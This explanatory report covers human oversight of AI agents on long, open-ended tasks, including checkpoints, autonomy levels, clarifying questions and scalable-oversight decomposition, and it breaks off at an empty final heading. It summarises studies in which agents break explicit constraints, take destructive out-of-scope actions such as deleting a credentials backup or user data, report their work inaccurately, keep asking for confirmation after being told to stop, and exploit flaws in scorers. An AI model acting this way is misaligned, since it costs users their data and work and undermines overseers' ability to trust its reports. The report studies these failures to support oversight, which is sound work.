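# Human oversight of AI agents on long, open-ended tasks: task breakdown, clarifying questions, checkpoints and visible steps

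## Handing a long task to an agent, and where a person can step in

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by calling tools in a loop. The tools let it run code, query a database, browse the web or send messages, and the model reads each result before it picks the next step. People now give agents whole tasks in one request, such as repairing a program or researching and writing a report, and get back finished work. Sometimes that work matches the request's wording but isn't what the person wanted. Human oversight of agents covers the ways a person can prevent or correct this: splitting the task up, answering the agent's questions, approving its plans and actions, stopping it partway, and checking what it did.

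### How an agent works through a task

A program called the harness, or scaffold, sends the model the request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with text that names a tool and its arguments, for instance a database query. The harness runs the query, adds the returned rows to the text, and calls the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of a tool call, or until the harness reaches a limit on time or cost.

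In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) describe the whole system as $S = (M, H, E, U)$, where $M$ is the model, $H$ the harness, $E$ the environment in which actions take effect, and $U$ the user or institution that delegates the authority to act. The split matters for oversight because a developer can add a pause for approval to the harness without changing the model, while recognising that a request has two possible readings depends much more on the model. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) report in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, that the same model completes measurably longer tasks inside a better harness.

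In this report, a run is everything an agent does between receiving a task and handing back a result (also called a "trajectory" or "episode" in papers). The trace is the record of the run's steps that the person can see, which may be much shorter than the full log. Intent is what the person wants from the task, including anything they didn't write down. A checkpoint is a point where the agent stops until a person approves, corrects or answers it.

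### One request, one deliverable

Someone who works with a chatbot turn by turn supervises it almost without trying. For example, an analyst asks for revenue by customer, notices that one customer on the list has closed its account, asks for a new list without it, and only then asks for a chart. Each reply is short, and a misunderstanding wastes about one message.

Now suppose the analyst gives an agent the whole job: "a report on our top customers last quarter". Some time later a polished document comes back. The request left out at least four things the agent needed:

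- who will read the report, and in what format;
- whether "top" means revenue or number of orders;
- which of the company's database tables to use;
- whether quarters are fiscal or calendar. (A company whose fiscal year starts in February ends its third quarter on October 31, a month after the calendar quarter.)

With two candidate tables, the last three gaps alone allow eight different rankings, even before considering the reader. Whichever ranking the agent produces, the queries run without errors, the totals add up, and the document looks equally finished. In the chat, the analyst would have settled most of these points along the way, perhaps without noticing that they were decisions. When the task is handed over, the agent settles them and the analyst sees only the result.

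### What makes a task long, and what makes it open-ended

Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions needed to complete it, so volume alone doesn't make a task long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page explaining the evaluation nonprofit's measurements, treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could divide them up. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

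Early mistakes are damaging because later steps depend on them. If 100 steps all had to go right, and each independently did so 99% of the time, the whole run would succeed about 37% of the time. Real agents do better than this when they notice and repair their errors. An agent can see that a query has failed, but if it misreads "top", nothing alerts it to the mistake, and it builds the rest of the report on that reading.

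A task is open-ended when no complete test of success exists. For the customer report, software can check that the figures match the database and that the percentages sum to 100, but not that this is the report the analyst had in mind. Most measurements of agents are designed to avoid this difficulty. METR's standard tasks are self-contained, well-specified and scorable by a program, and METR warns that they are much cleaner than most paid work. When its researchers scored agents' work holistically instead of by algorithm, performance dropped substantially.

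### How long agents now work alone

METR's time horizon is the usual measure of how long a task an agent can handle. It is the task length, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an agent is likely to succeed half the time. METR's newest measurements are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

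METR says that the horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can act alone, so a week-long horizon does not mean that an agent can safely go a week without supervision. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Zhu and Cai add that a 50% success rate is below what many deployments need.

Figures from inside AI companies show much more human involvement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported that the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, and that its researchers were delegating longer tasks than before. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that by November agents at OpenAI completed 46% of two-to-four-hour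 research tasks without human help. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data. The exact ratio is unreliable because it compares an estimate with a measurement on different tasks, but a gap that large is hard to explain by noise.

Agents are weakest at work that calls for judgment. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

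### Where a person can step in

The openings for a person fall before, during and after the run.

| When | How the person comes in | In the customer report |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Breakdown: person or agent splits the task into smaller decisions | Settle the list of customers first, then write about them |
| Before | Clarifying questions | The agent asks whether "top" means revenue or orders |
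| Before | Plan approval | The analyst reads the plan and replaces the wrong table |
| During | Action approval | The agent stops before emailing the report to the sales team |
| During | Interruption | The analyst sees calendar dates in the trace and stops the run |
| During | Questions that come up in the work | The agent finds two revenue tables that disagree, and asks which to trust |
| After | Review | The analyst checks the report, and perhaps the trace |

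Correcting the agent takes the least work before the run, when there is nothing to redo, but that is also when the person and the agent know least. Nobody can ask about two conflicting tables until someone has opened the database, and the analyst may not realise that the format matters until there is a draft. At the end, the person can inspect everything, but the choice of table is easy to miss in one line of code behind a page of confident prose, and changing it may mean redoing the rest. Interruptions are weak in a different way, because they happen only if the person is watching. Plan approvals, action approvals and questions are checkpoints, so the run waits for the person.

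Developers who use coding agents already step in at all of these stages. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 of them in August and September 2026, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), followed by a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) and changes beyond the request (51%). Only 34% had intervened over a risky or destructive command. When asked where an agent should stop and check in, 65% chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code and 57% chose ambiguous instructions. These figures come from volunteers' recollections rather than logs of behaviour, but the order of the reasons is plausible because an agent can misread any task, while only some tasks involve a dangerous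 command.

### Five roles for the user

The number of these openings a person has depends on how the developer built the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the role left to the user. It describes five ways the work could go on a single request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, with the model, tools and environment kept the same. The same exercise works on the customer report.

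An *operator* plans and directs the work, and the agent helps when asked. For example, the analyst opens the orders table and the agent suggests a query. A *collaborator* shares planning and execution with the agent. The analyst might pick the customers while the agent drafts the charts. The analyst can also edit the agent's work or take it over at any time. A *consultant* lets the agent lead, and the agent asks for preferences and expertise. The analyst can comment, pause the run and request changes, but may not be able to edit the work directly.

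An *approver* hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it can't clear alone, needs a password, or is about to do something consequential. An *observer* gets an activity log and an emergency off switch. Feng and colleagues use the report's format to show how a consultant differs from an approver. The agent asks a consultant what the report should achieve, whereas it picks a format itself and asks an approver to confirm it. An approver can therefore accept many reasonable-looking defaults without ever saying what the report is for, and Feng and colleagues worry about this kind of rubber-stamping.

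Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can have a very capable agent consult its user at every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. More user involvement isn't always better, in their view, because when the material is too complex for the user to follow, intervention may introduce errors the agent would have avoided. The survey by Wu and colleagues gives some support to the idea that autonomy is a choice. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they granted, while differences between kinds of work, such as testing or planning, explained only 2.1%.

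The scale works less well for measurement. Wu and colleagues first used the five roles in their questionnaire, but pilot participants struggled to interpret them, so they switched to a plain scale from close supervision to independent work. Zhu and Cai object to any single ladder of autonomy because it hides how much authority an agent has, how long its task persists, and how directly its actions affect the outside world. For example, the user would be an observer both when an agent drafts a report unattended in a sandbox and when it emails customers unattended. A person can also change roles within a run, acting as a collaborator on the plan and an approver for the email.

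### Older roots

Scales like this predate language models by decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five roles to classify companies' in-house agents by risk, traces the tradition to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation for undersea teleoperation. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), on industrial process plants, is the classic account of what goes wrong near the top of such a scale. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. People are poorly placed to do either. Even highly motivated people can keep effective watch for only about half an hour when very little happens on the display. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and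 a feel for the current state of the plant, which manual operators built up by arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shift.

Bainbridge's hardest case is a computer brought in because human judgment was not good enough, with a human to check its decisions. Bainbridge concludes, "The human monitor has been given an impossible task." Strauch, in a much later article also titled *Ironies of Automation*, called the problems still unresolved. The same difficulty now motivates scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people supervise AI on work they could not do or check unaided. An analyst who opens a finished customer report is in a similar position to the operator, responsible for work whose history they did not follow. But unlike an aircraft in flight, most agent runs can stop while somebody works out what is happening, and stopping usually causes only a delay.

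That leaves the matter of when stopping is worth the delay. In 1999 Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, treated it as a problem in decision theory. The test case was LookOut, a program that read a user's incoming email and could open the calendar and draft an appointment. Let $p$ be the probability, given the text of the message, that the user wants this done (goal $G$), and let $u$ be the value of each outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

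$$EU(\text{act}) = p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)$$

$$EU(\text{do nothing}) = p\,u(\neg A,G) + (1-p)\,u(\neg A,\neg G)$$

The expected utility of asking the user has the same form. Asking is usually worth less than acting if the user wants the appointment, because it takes a moment of their attention, and more if they don't. The program picks the option with the highest expected utility, which gives two thresholds on $p$. It does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

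Suppose, using invented numbers, that acting is worth 1 if the user wants it and 0 if not, doing nothing is worth 0.2 if the user wants action and 1 if not, and asking is worth 0.8 either way. The program should then do nothing when the probability that the user wants action is below 25%, ask when it is between 25% and 80%, and act when it is above 80%. If an unwanted appointment were easy to delete, so that acting wrongly was still worth 0.5, the upper threshold would fall to 60%. Horvitz also gave the program a less disruptive option than asking. When LookOut could not identify the day, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user.

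For the customer report, doing nothing is not an option, so the agent must either ask or act on the likeliest reading. A wrong reading can ruin the whole report, which argues for a high threshold for acting, while an analyst busy with other work is a reason for a lower one. The formula still applies well enough, but $p$ has to come from somewhere else. LookOut only had to judge whether the user wanted the calendar for a given message, and it started with a classifier trained on about 1,000 sorted emails. An agent asked for "a report on our top customers last quarter" isn't told which parts of the request are ambiguous. It has to notice that "top" has two readings before it can assign a probability to either.

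## How an agent meets the request and misses what the person wanted

When an agent picks the wrong meaning of "top", it is usually because the request left the choice open. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, call this the specification gap, the difference between the written request and the intent behind it. They pair it with the verification gap, the difference between what an agent produces and what the person can check, which keeps the person from finding the mistake.

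### The two gaps, and what a long run does to them

According to Zhou and colleagues, some people make incomplete requests because they don't know the field well enough to see which details matter, and others because they don't have time to write everything out. Limited knowledge and time also make it hard to check the agent's work. The analyst may be able to rerun every query behind the customer report, but doing so would use up much of the time saved by delegating it. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), a study of how 16 professionals write specifications for long AI projects, cites earlier findings that people struggle to say precisely what they want even on small, well-defined tasks. People who delegate larger tasks often write very long "mega-prompts" to compensate.

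Even a long prompt can't include what its author doesn't know. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop whose online checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks the agent to add a module that retries the payment. But the request logs show that most timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation was lost, so retrying them would charge customers twice.

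Liu and colleagues define the specification gap as the difference between the requirements the user states and the true requirements of the task, $R = \{r_1, \dots, r_n\}$. The outcome of a finished piece of work $x$ is

$$U(x;R) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} r_i(x)$$

where $r_i(x)$ is 1 if the work meets requirement $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. One unmet requirement makes the whole outcome 0. On this definition the gap includes facts about the project that the user has never learned, as well as preferences the user left unsaid. A question can draw out a preference. The shop owner can't answer a question about lost confirmations without reading the logs, and the agent could read them itself.

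Both gaps tend to grow with the length of a run, because a longer task contains more choices that the request doesn't cover and leaves more work to check at the end. Later steps can also make an early misreading harder to spot. For example, an agent might rank customers by number of orders when the analyst meant revenue. It may then explain why the top customers order so often and recommend a volume discount for them, and because these later steps fit the ranking, they make it look better supported than it is. Zhou and colleagues want ambiguity settled before the model commits to a wrong path. If it isn't, somebody has to find the choice afterwards. The benchmark in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether monitors can spot consequential choices that an agent never raised with the user and locate the evidence for them.

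### Four kinds of missing information

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) sort missing information into four kinds, based on which omissions made agents fail or diverge across 33 simulated office tasks. One of their examples is "List top customers."

| Kind | What the agent doesn't know | In the customer report |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to deliver, and what counts as done | A one-page summary for the board, or a spreadsheet for the sales team? |
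| Constraint | The rules, thresholds or methods to apply | Does "top" mean revenue or number of orders? |
| Input | Which data, file or system to use | Which of the two revenue tables? |
| Context | Background that insiders take for granted | Does the company count fiscal or calendar quarters? |

Some of these wrong guesses are easier to notice than others. The analyst will see at once that the report is a spreadsheet, but might not notice on a quick reading that the ranking is by orders.

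### What agents do when information is missing

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of different omissions. They adapted 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks and prepared seven versions of each, one complete and six with an ambiguous or missing goal, context or set of constraints. These categories differ slightly from those in *LHAW*, because context includes the inputs and a constraint is a rule about what the agent may do, such as a ban on opening certain files. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. Programs checked every run against the complete task, including any rules the request left out.

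| Version of the task | Completed | Kept to the constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents mostly failed to finish tasks without a clear goal. The figures overstate this somewhat, because agents that stopped to ask a sensible question got no reply and their tasks counted as unfinished. Agents also used more tokens when the context was ambiguous, about 181,000 per run compared with 107,000 with complete instructions, perhaps because they were comparing possible sources.

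Missing constraints are the most worrying case for oversight. Agents completed as many tasks as before, but every completed run broke a rule the agent had not been given. This result partly reflects the study's design, since Huang and colleagues gave the agents tools that reached protected information or acted outside the rules. Still, the person who had the rule in mind receives finished work that gives no hint of the breach.

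Huang and colleagues also estimated how much answering the agents' questions would have helped. They replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked something with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of that task. Estimated success with a missing goal rose from 12.5% to 36.6%, but with missing constraints it reached only 3.2%, because agents can carry on without knowing about a rule and rarely asked about constraints.

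Coding products show the same problem on harmless requests. In one scenario from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two files are junk, two belong to the project, and the fifth is a backup with the only copy of the credentials for the live system. A cautious agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. Three of the four products deleted the backup. These runs would still pass a test of whether the agent had finished the job, because the junk is gone.

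Qu and colleagues built 500 such scenarios and ran them about 7,500 times in total. They also prepared 76 matched pairs of requests that differed only in whether they stated what the agent was allowed to touch. In Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6, removing that statement raised the share of runs with out-of-scope actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. The effect was only 2.6 percentage points in the main set, where the wording, files and other features also varied, so a scope statement probably helps much less in general than the matched pairs suggest.

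The choice of product made a larger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and in 1.1% in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. The two products also differ in other ways, so the pause may not explain the whole difference.

### When the person doesn't know either

Liu and colleagues tested whether agents can discover requirements that their user is unaware of, such as charging the customer only once in the shop example. Their benchmark, TiGanEval, has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks. Each task has five requirements that an agent could work out from the project's code, records or test runs. The opening instruction covered at most two of the five, and in 39% of tasks it covered none. A language model played the user. After a failed submission, the model was told only about a visible consequence, such as a customer being charged twice,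 and wrote a new instruction.

With complete instructions, the eight strongest models met all five requirements in 60.9% to 82.8% of tasks. With partial instructions, their success rates on the first submission were 53 to 67 percentage points lower. GPT-5.6 Sol met 48.8% of the individual requirements but all five in only 10.9% of tasks. After four submissions with feedback, the eight models met all five requirements in 23.4% to 62.5% of tasks. In one common failure, a model fixed the reported symptom but did not meet the underlying rule, for example by refunding one double charge without preventing the next.

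Telling the models to treat the instruction as evidence and investigate the project before deciding what to deliver raised the share of requirements met on the first submission by 16 to 34 points, compared with telling them to treat the instruction as the full specification. A separate planning phase didn't raise the rate of full success for any of the three models tested with it. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out a plan that covered only part of the task.

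In an audit of 100 failed runs, Liu and colleagues traced 72 to poor use of available evidence. In 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. In 21, the agent's own test printed the violation, but the agent changed nothing.

Every task in TiGanEval contains a gap by design, so these drops don't show how often agents fail on everyday requests. The OpenAI models in the test also predate GPT-6 Astra, and newer models may do better. Liu and colleagues examined real requests in 100 sessions from *SWE-chat*, a dataset of developers working with coding agents (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). In 56% of the sessions, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. Annotators judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. They assumed the agent could use everything that had appeared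 by that point, including errors from its own work, so it could presumably have anticipated a smaller share at the start.

### What developers object to in real sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of what goes wrong in ordinary use. Its dataset contains 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 software projects. Of these, 14,789 were chat histories that developers had published with a tool called SpecStory, and the rest came from an early version of SWE-chat.

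Tang and colleagues counted an episode of misalignment only if the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did. GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because a complaint in turn 8 may make sense only alongside an instruction in turn 3, and it had to support every episode with quotations. It proposed 29,896 episodes. A second pass discarded 46% of them because the developer had never expressed dissatisfaction or the claim depended on something the log didn't show, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% genuine. On 30 sessions, the average rating for completeness was 1.77 out of 2. GPT-5.4 then labelled each episode's form, its cause, the damage, and whether anyone had resolved it.

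| Form | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misread the developer's intent | 26.95% | Built infinite scrolling when asked for pagination |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | 22.58% | Confirmed that a feature was complete, which then failed on a missing database column |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | Added a test that expected the wrong year |
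| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | Blamed stale settings for errors that were in the source files |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% | Changed a presentation's proportions when asked why one slide was landscape |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.87% | Used the syntax of one command shell in another |

The shares add up to more than 100% because about 30% of episodes have more than one label.

In 44.10% of the misread-intent episodes, the developer's request left out a detail that mattered. In a typical case, a developer asked, "could we paginate?", and the agent made the page load more items as the user scrolled. The developer then asked how to get to the next page. Infinite scrolling is a reasonable reading of the request, but one short question beforehand would have revealed what the developer wanted.

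In 73.68% of the episodes where an agent broke a constraint, it had received a clear instruction and failed to follow it. For instance, developers told agents to mark tasks as done only after explicit approval, and the agents marked them done without it. Better clarifying questions would not prevent these failures. Some agents even kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them to stop.

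Tang and colleagues attributed 15.36% of all episodes to an underspecified request and 36.49% to a failure to follow a clear one. Cause is one of their less reliable labels: GPT-5.4 agreed with the experts on 72% of a test sample and could not determine a cause for 26.85% of episodes. Even so, among the failures that developers complained about, failure to follow a clear request was more than twice as common as an underspecified request, and clarifying questions can't help when the request is already clear.

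In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust, and just 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, an agent adding passwordless login destroyed the existing user data, and its next set of changes would have deleted the user database again. The low rate of damage may depend on people watching the agents. Only 9.33% of episodes reached a visible resolution within the conversation. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back, and in 2.99% it corrected itself unprompted.

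The findings are less reassuring for people who delegate more. Tang and colleagues compared sessions inside a code editor with command-line sessions, where developers tend to hand over broader tasks. Broken constraints made up 49.49% of the command-line episodes and 32.26% of those in editors. When an agent caused damage, the damage reached external systems in 7.82% of command-line cases and 1.60% of editor cases. The two groups also used different agents and did different work, so delegation may not be the cause of these differences.

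The overall rate of misalignment per turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but broken constraints and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the remaining cases. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code, which is easy to test, more than obedience or honest reporting. That fits the trend, but they didn't test the idea.

### What nobody objects to

The method finds only failures that a developer noticed and mentioned. It misses a small bug that a developer fixes without comment, and it would miss the ranking from the wrong table if the analyst never learned of the mistake. Tang and colleagues point out that the omissions are uneven, because developers complain more reliably about broken constraints than about minor coding errors. People also tend to overlook plausible misreadings of their requests, so underspecified requests probably cause more than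 15.36% of all failures.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to count failures of this kind in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, using Claude Opus 4.6 to annotate them. In 79% of the conversations that had gone wrong, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. In one common type, which they call the silent mismatch, the answer serves a different goal from the user's but is plausible enough that nobody remarks on it.

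The 79% figure should be read with care because in most of the conversations the user wrote only one message, so they had no chance to object. In longer conversations the figure was 50%. Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single messages to four newer models. These models failed much less often. Most of their failures were still invisible, but that was almost inevitable with no follow-up message. The 50% figure is therefore the better guide, though it comes from old chatbots rather than agents.

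Baumann and colleagues' *SWE-chat* dataset shows how often people correct an agent when they stay involved. The September 2026 version holds almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects, up from 6,000 sessions in the first release in April. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts and interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, for a combined 50.2%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Pushback includes bug reports and details that the user adds along the way, so the combined figure does not measure how often the agent misunderstood the user.

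Of the code that agents wrote, 59.4% was included in the changes that users saved to their projects, compared with 44.3% in the April version. Agents may have improved, but the number of projects also grew from 205 to 707, and the share of sessions using Claude Code fell from 85% to 68.8%. Pushback didn't fall over the same period. Tang and colleagues cite a figure of 41% from the April version.

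Most sessions still went well, with an AI judge giving 87.5% of them at least 50 out of 100. That figure somewhat overstates success because the dataset omits sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely. The scores also measure the agent and its user together. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 20 seconds, so the user had frequent chances to correct mistakes, while someone who hands over the whole customer report and comes back for the result has only one.

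People seem to check less when they delegate more. In 41.1% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code. Users kept 65.0% of the agent's lines in those sessions, compared with 55.9% when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that this could mean better code or less scrutiny. Less scrutiny fits their security scans better. Code written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, about three times the rate for shared code, although the difference may also reflect the kinds of work developers delegate.

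## Breaking the task into decisions a person can judge

An analyst who doesn't have time to rerun every query behind the customer report can still say in a few seconds whether "top" means revenue. Decomposition, one of the main approaches to scalable oversight, splits a task that a person can't judge as a whole into parts that they can. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, add the condition that such supervision must stay reliable once the models are about as capable as people or more so. The early research was mostly about training, because people can't reward a model for good answers if they can't tell which answers are good. Someone who has handed over a single piece of work has much the same problem, since they have to decide whether the result is good enough to use.

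### Splitting up questions, books and proofs

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) wanted to train models on jobs too big for one person to judge. One of their examples is choosing between two designs for a public transit system. Waiting to see which design works better would take about ten years. A person could instead ask an AI model narrower questions, such as what each design would cost to build, which groups of riders it would serve badly, and how often it would break down. The person would then weigh the answers using value judgments, such as how much risk is acceptable.

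Their method, iterated amplification, turns this into a training loop. Let $H$ be the person, $X$ the model, and $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ the person working with several copies of the model.

1. $H$ receives a question, puts subquestions to $X$, and composes an answer from the replies.
2. A second model, $H'$, learns to imitate how $H$ picks subquestions and combines the replies.
3. $H'$ and $X$ together answer many more questions.
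4. $X$ learns to give those same answers directly, without the splitting.

At first the replies from $X$ are useless, and $H$ can answer only easy questions. Once $X$ has learned to answer those, $H$ can use $X$'s replies to answer slightly harder ones, and the process repeats. $X$ has something to learn as long as $H$ and $X$ together do better than $X$ alone, so the splitting doesn't have to be efficient.

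Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems. In one, the model had to work out where an item ends up after the same shuffle $\sigma$ is repeated dozens of times. Shuffling 20 times can be split into shuffling 10 times and then 10 times more, because $\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))$. $X$ learned all five problems almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program that split the tasks, while ordinary training used tens of millions of solved examples. But that program was hand-written and took the place of a person, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can split up real tasks.

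The next large test did involve people. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise short passages of a novel, then to summarise the summaries until only one was left. Human labellers judged each summary only against the text it summarised, so they never had to read the whole book. Collecting the same kind of feedback on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example. Readers can also use the intermediate summaries to trace a surprising claim back to the passage it came from.

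On 40 popular books from 2020, over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 and over 15% scored 5, but their average score was well below that of human-written summaries. Whole-book summaries scored lower than any of the separate pieces because mistakes at each level carried over into the next.

Solutions to maths problems are already divided into steps, and researchers have used them to compare feedback on the final answer with feedback on each step. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found that the two kinds of feedback produced similar rates of wrong answers on school problems but differed more in their effect on the reasoning. Among solutions that reached the right answer, 12.4% contained a faulty step in the best model trained by reinforcement learning directly on final answers, compared with 3.8%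 in the best model trained on steps.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder problems and far more feedback, with about 800,000 human labels on individual steps. They trained a model on these labels to score solutions, then tested it by having it pick the best of many attempts. On recent science and maths exams, its pick was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a scorer trained on final answers.

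This success doesn't carry over easily to agents. A line of algebra is right or wrong whatever the reader wants, but querying the orders table is a correct step only if the analyst meant orders. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, notes that open-ended agent work often lacks reliable labels for steps. Researchers who extend step feedback to agents therefore have to estimate an action's value from how the run turned out, according to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), and that brings back the original difficulty of judging the outcome. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained on such scores can also learn to exploit the scorer's flaws, which raises the scores without improving the reasoning.

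### The sandwich test

It is hard to test a method for supervising a model on tasks that are too difficult for people to judge. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this, known as sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than an ordinary person but an expert can still check the result. A non-expert supervises the model using the method under test, without the expert's help, and the expert judges the outcome at the end.

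Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with a chatbot and two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set came from specialised exams. The other was about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and its five-minute limit was too short to read the story properly. The method they tested was simply talking to the chatbot.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
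| Chatbot alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |

People using an unreliable model did better than the model did alone. They did this partly by splitting questions up, for example by asking about each answer option separately and restarting the chat in between to expose contradictions. The evidence is thin, though, with only four people per task after Bowman and colleagues dropped one unusually strong participant from each group. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which real supervisors don't. On the exam questions where the group's combined answer had the highest possible confidence, it was wrong 19% of the time.

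### Turning a request into a tree of questions

Zhou and colleagues apply the sandwich test to a case where the right answer depends on what one person wants, unlike multiple-choice questions, which have the same correct answer for everyone. Their non-expert starts with a request for a website, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". The agent must then write a product requirements document, which describes what the software should do and is much easier to check than finished code. Instead of splitting up the work so that a person can judge it, as Christiano and colleagues did, Zhou and colleagues split up the request so that the person can say what they want before the work begins.

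The agent first expands the request into a tree of topics. The tree always has the same five main branches: product overview, core functions, non-functional requirements (such as speed and security), user experience, and business rules. Each branch divides into narrower topics until the leaves are small enough to cover in one short conversation.

The agent then goes through the leaves one branch at a time. At each leaf, it usually asks the person to choose between options or rank them, and the person adds a confidence rating between 0 and 1. When confidence is low, the agent explains more and guides the discussion more firmly. If the person answers "don't care", the agent drops the point or tries another angle, and if they answer "don't know", it explains the choice in plainer language.

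When the agent finishes a leaf, it writes up the answers as a short specification and adds it to a running record. It then rereads the record and revises the rest of the tree by adding, deleting or rewriting topics. In one example, a Spanish-language news site, the user put professional readers first and chose data-driven journalism as the site's main strength. The agent then deleted an upcoming topic on market analysis. Once no leaves remain, a model combines the record into the final document, with instructions not to introduce new features.

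For the customer report, with invented answers, part of the process might look like this:

| Leaf | The agent's question | The analyst's answer | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | The board, the sales team or finance? | The board (0.9) | Deletes a leaf about contact details for each account |
| Ranking | By revenue or by number of orders? | Revenue (0.8) | Adds a leaf about how to count revenue |
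| Revenue | Use the billing table or the receipts table? | Don't know | Asks again: should unpaid bills count? |
| Revenue | Should unpaid bills count? | No (0.9) | Chooses the receipts table |
| Period | Fiscal or calendar quarter? | Fiscal (1.0) | Fixes the dates for every query |
| Charts | Bars or lines? | Don't care | Picks one itself |

This approach helps most with the question about unpaid bills, because the analyst has no basis for choosing between two table names but has a firm view on unpaid bills. However, the agent can ask that question only after finding out how the two tables differ, and the agent in the study asks all its questions before any building starts. Questions also can't uncover facts the user never learned, such as the lost payment confirmations in the shop example.

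### How well the tree worked

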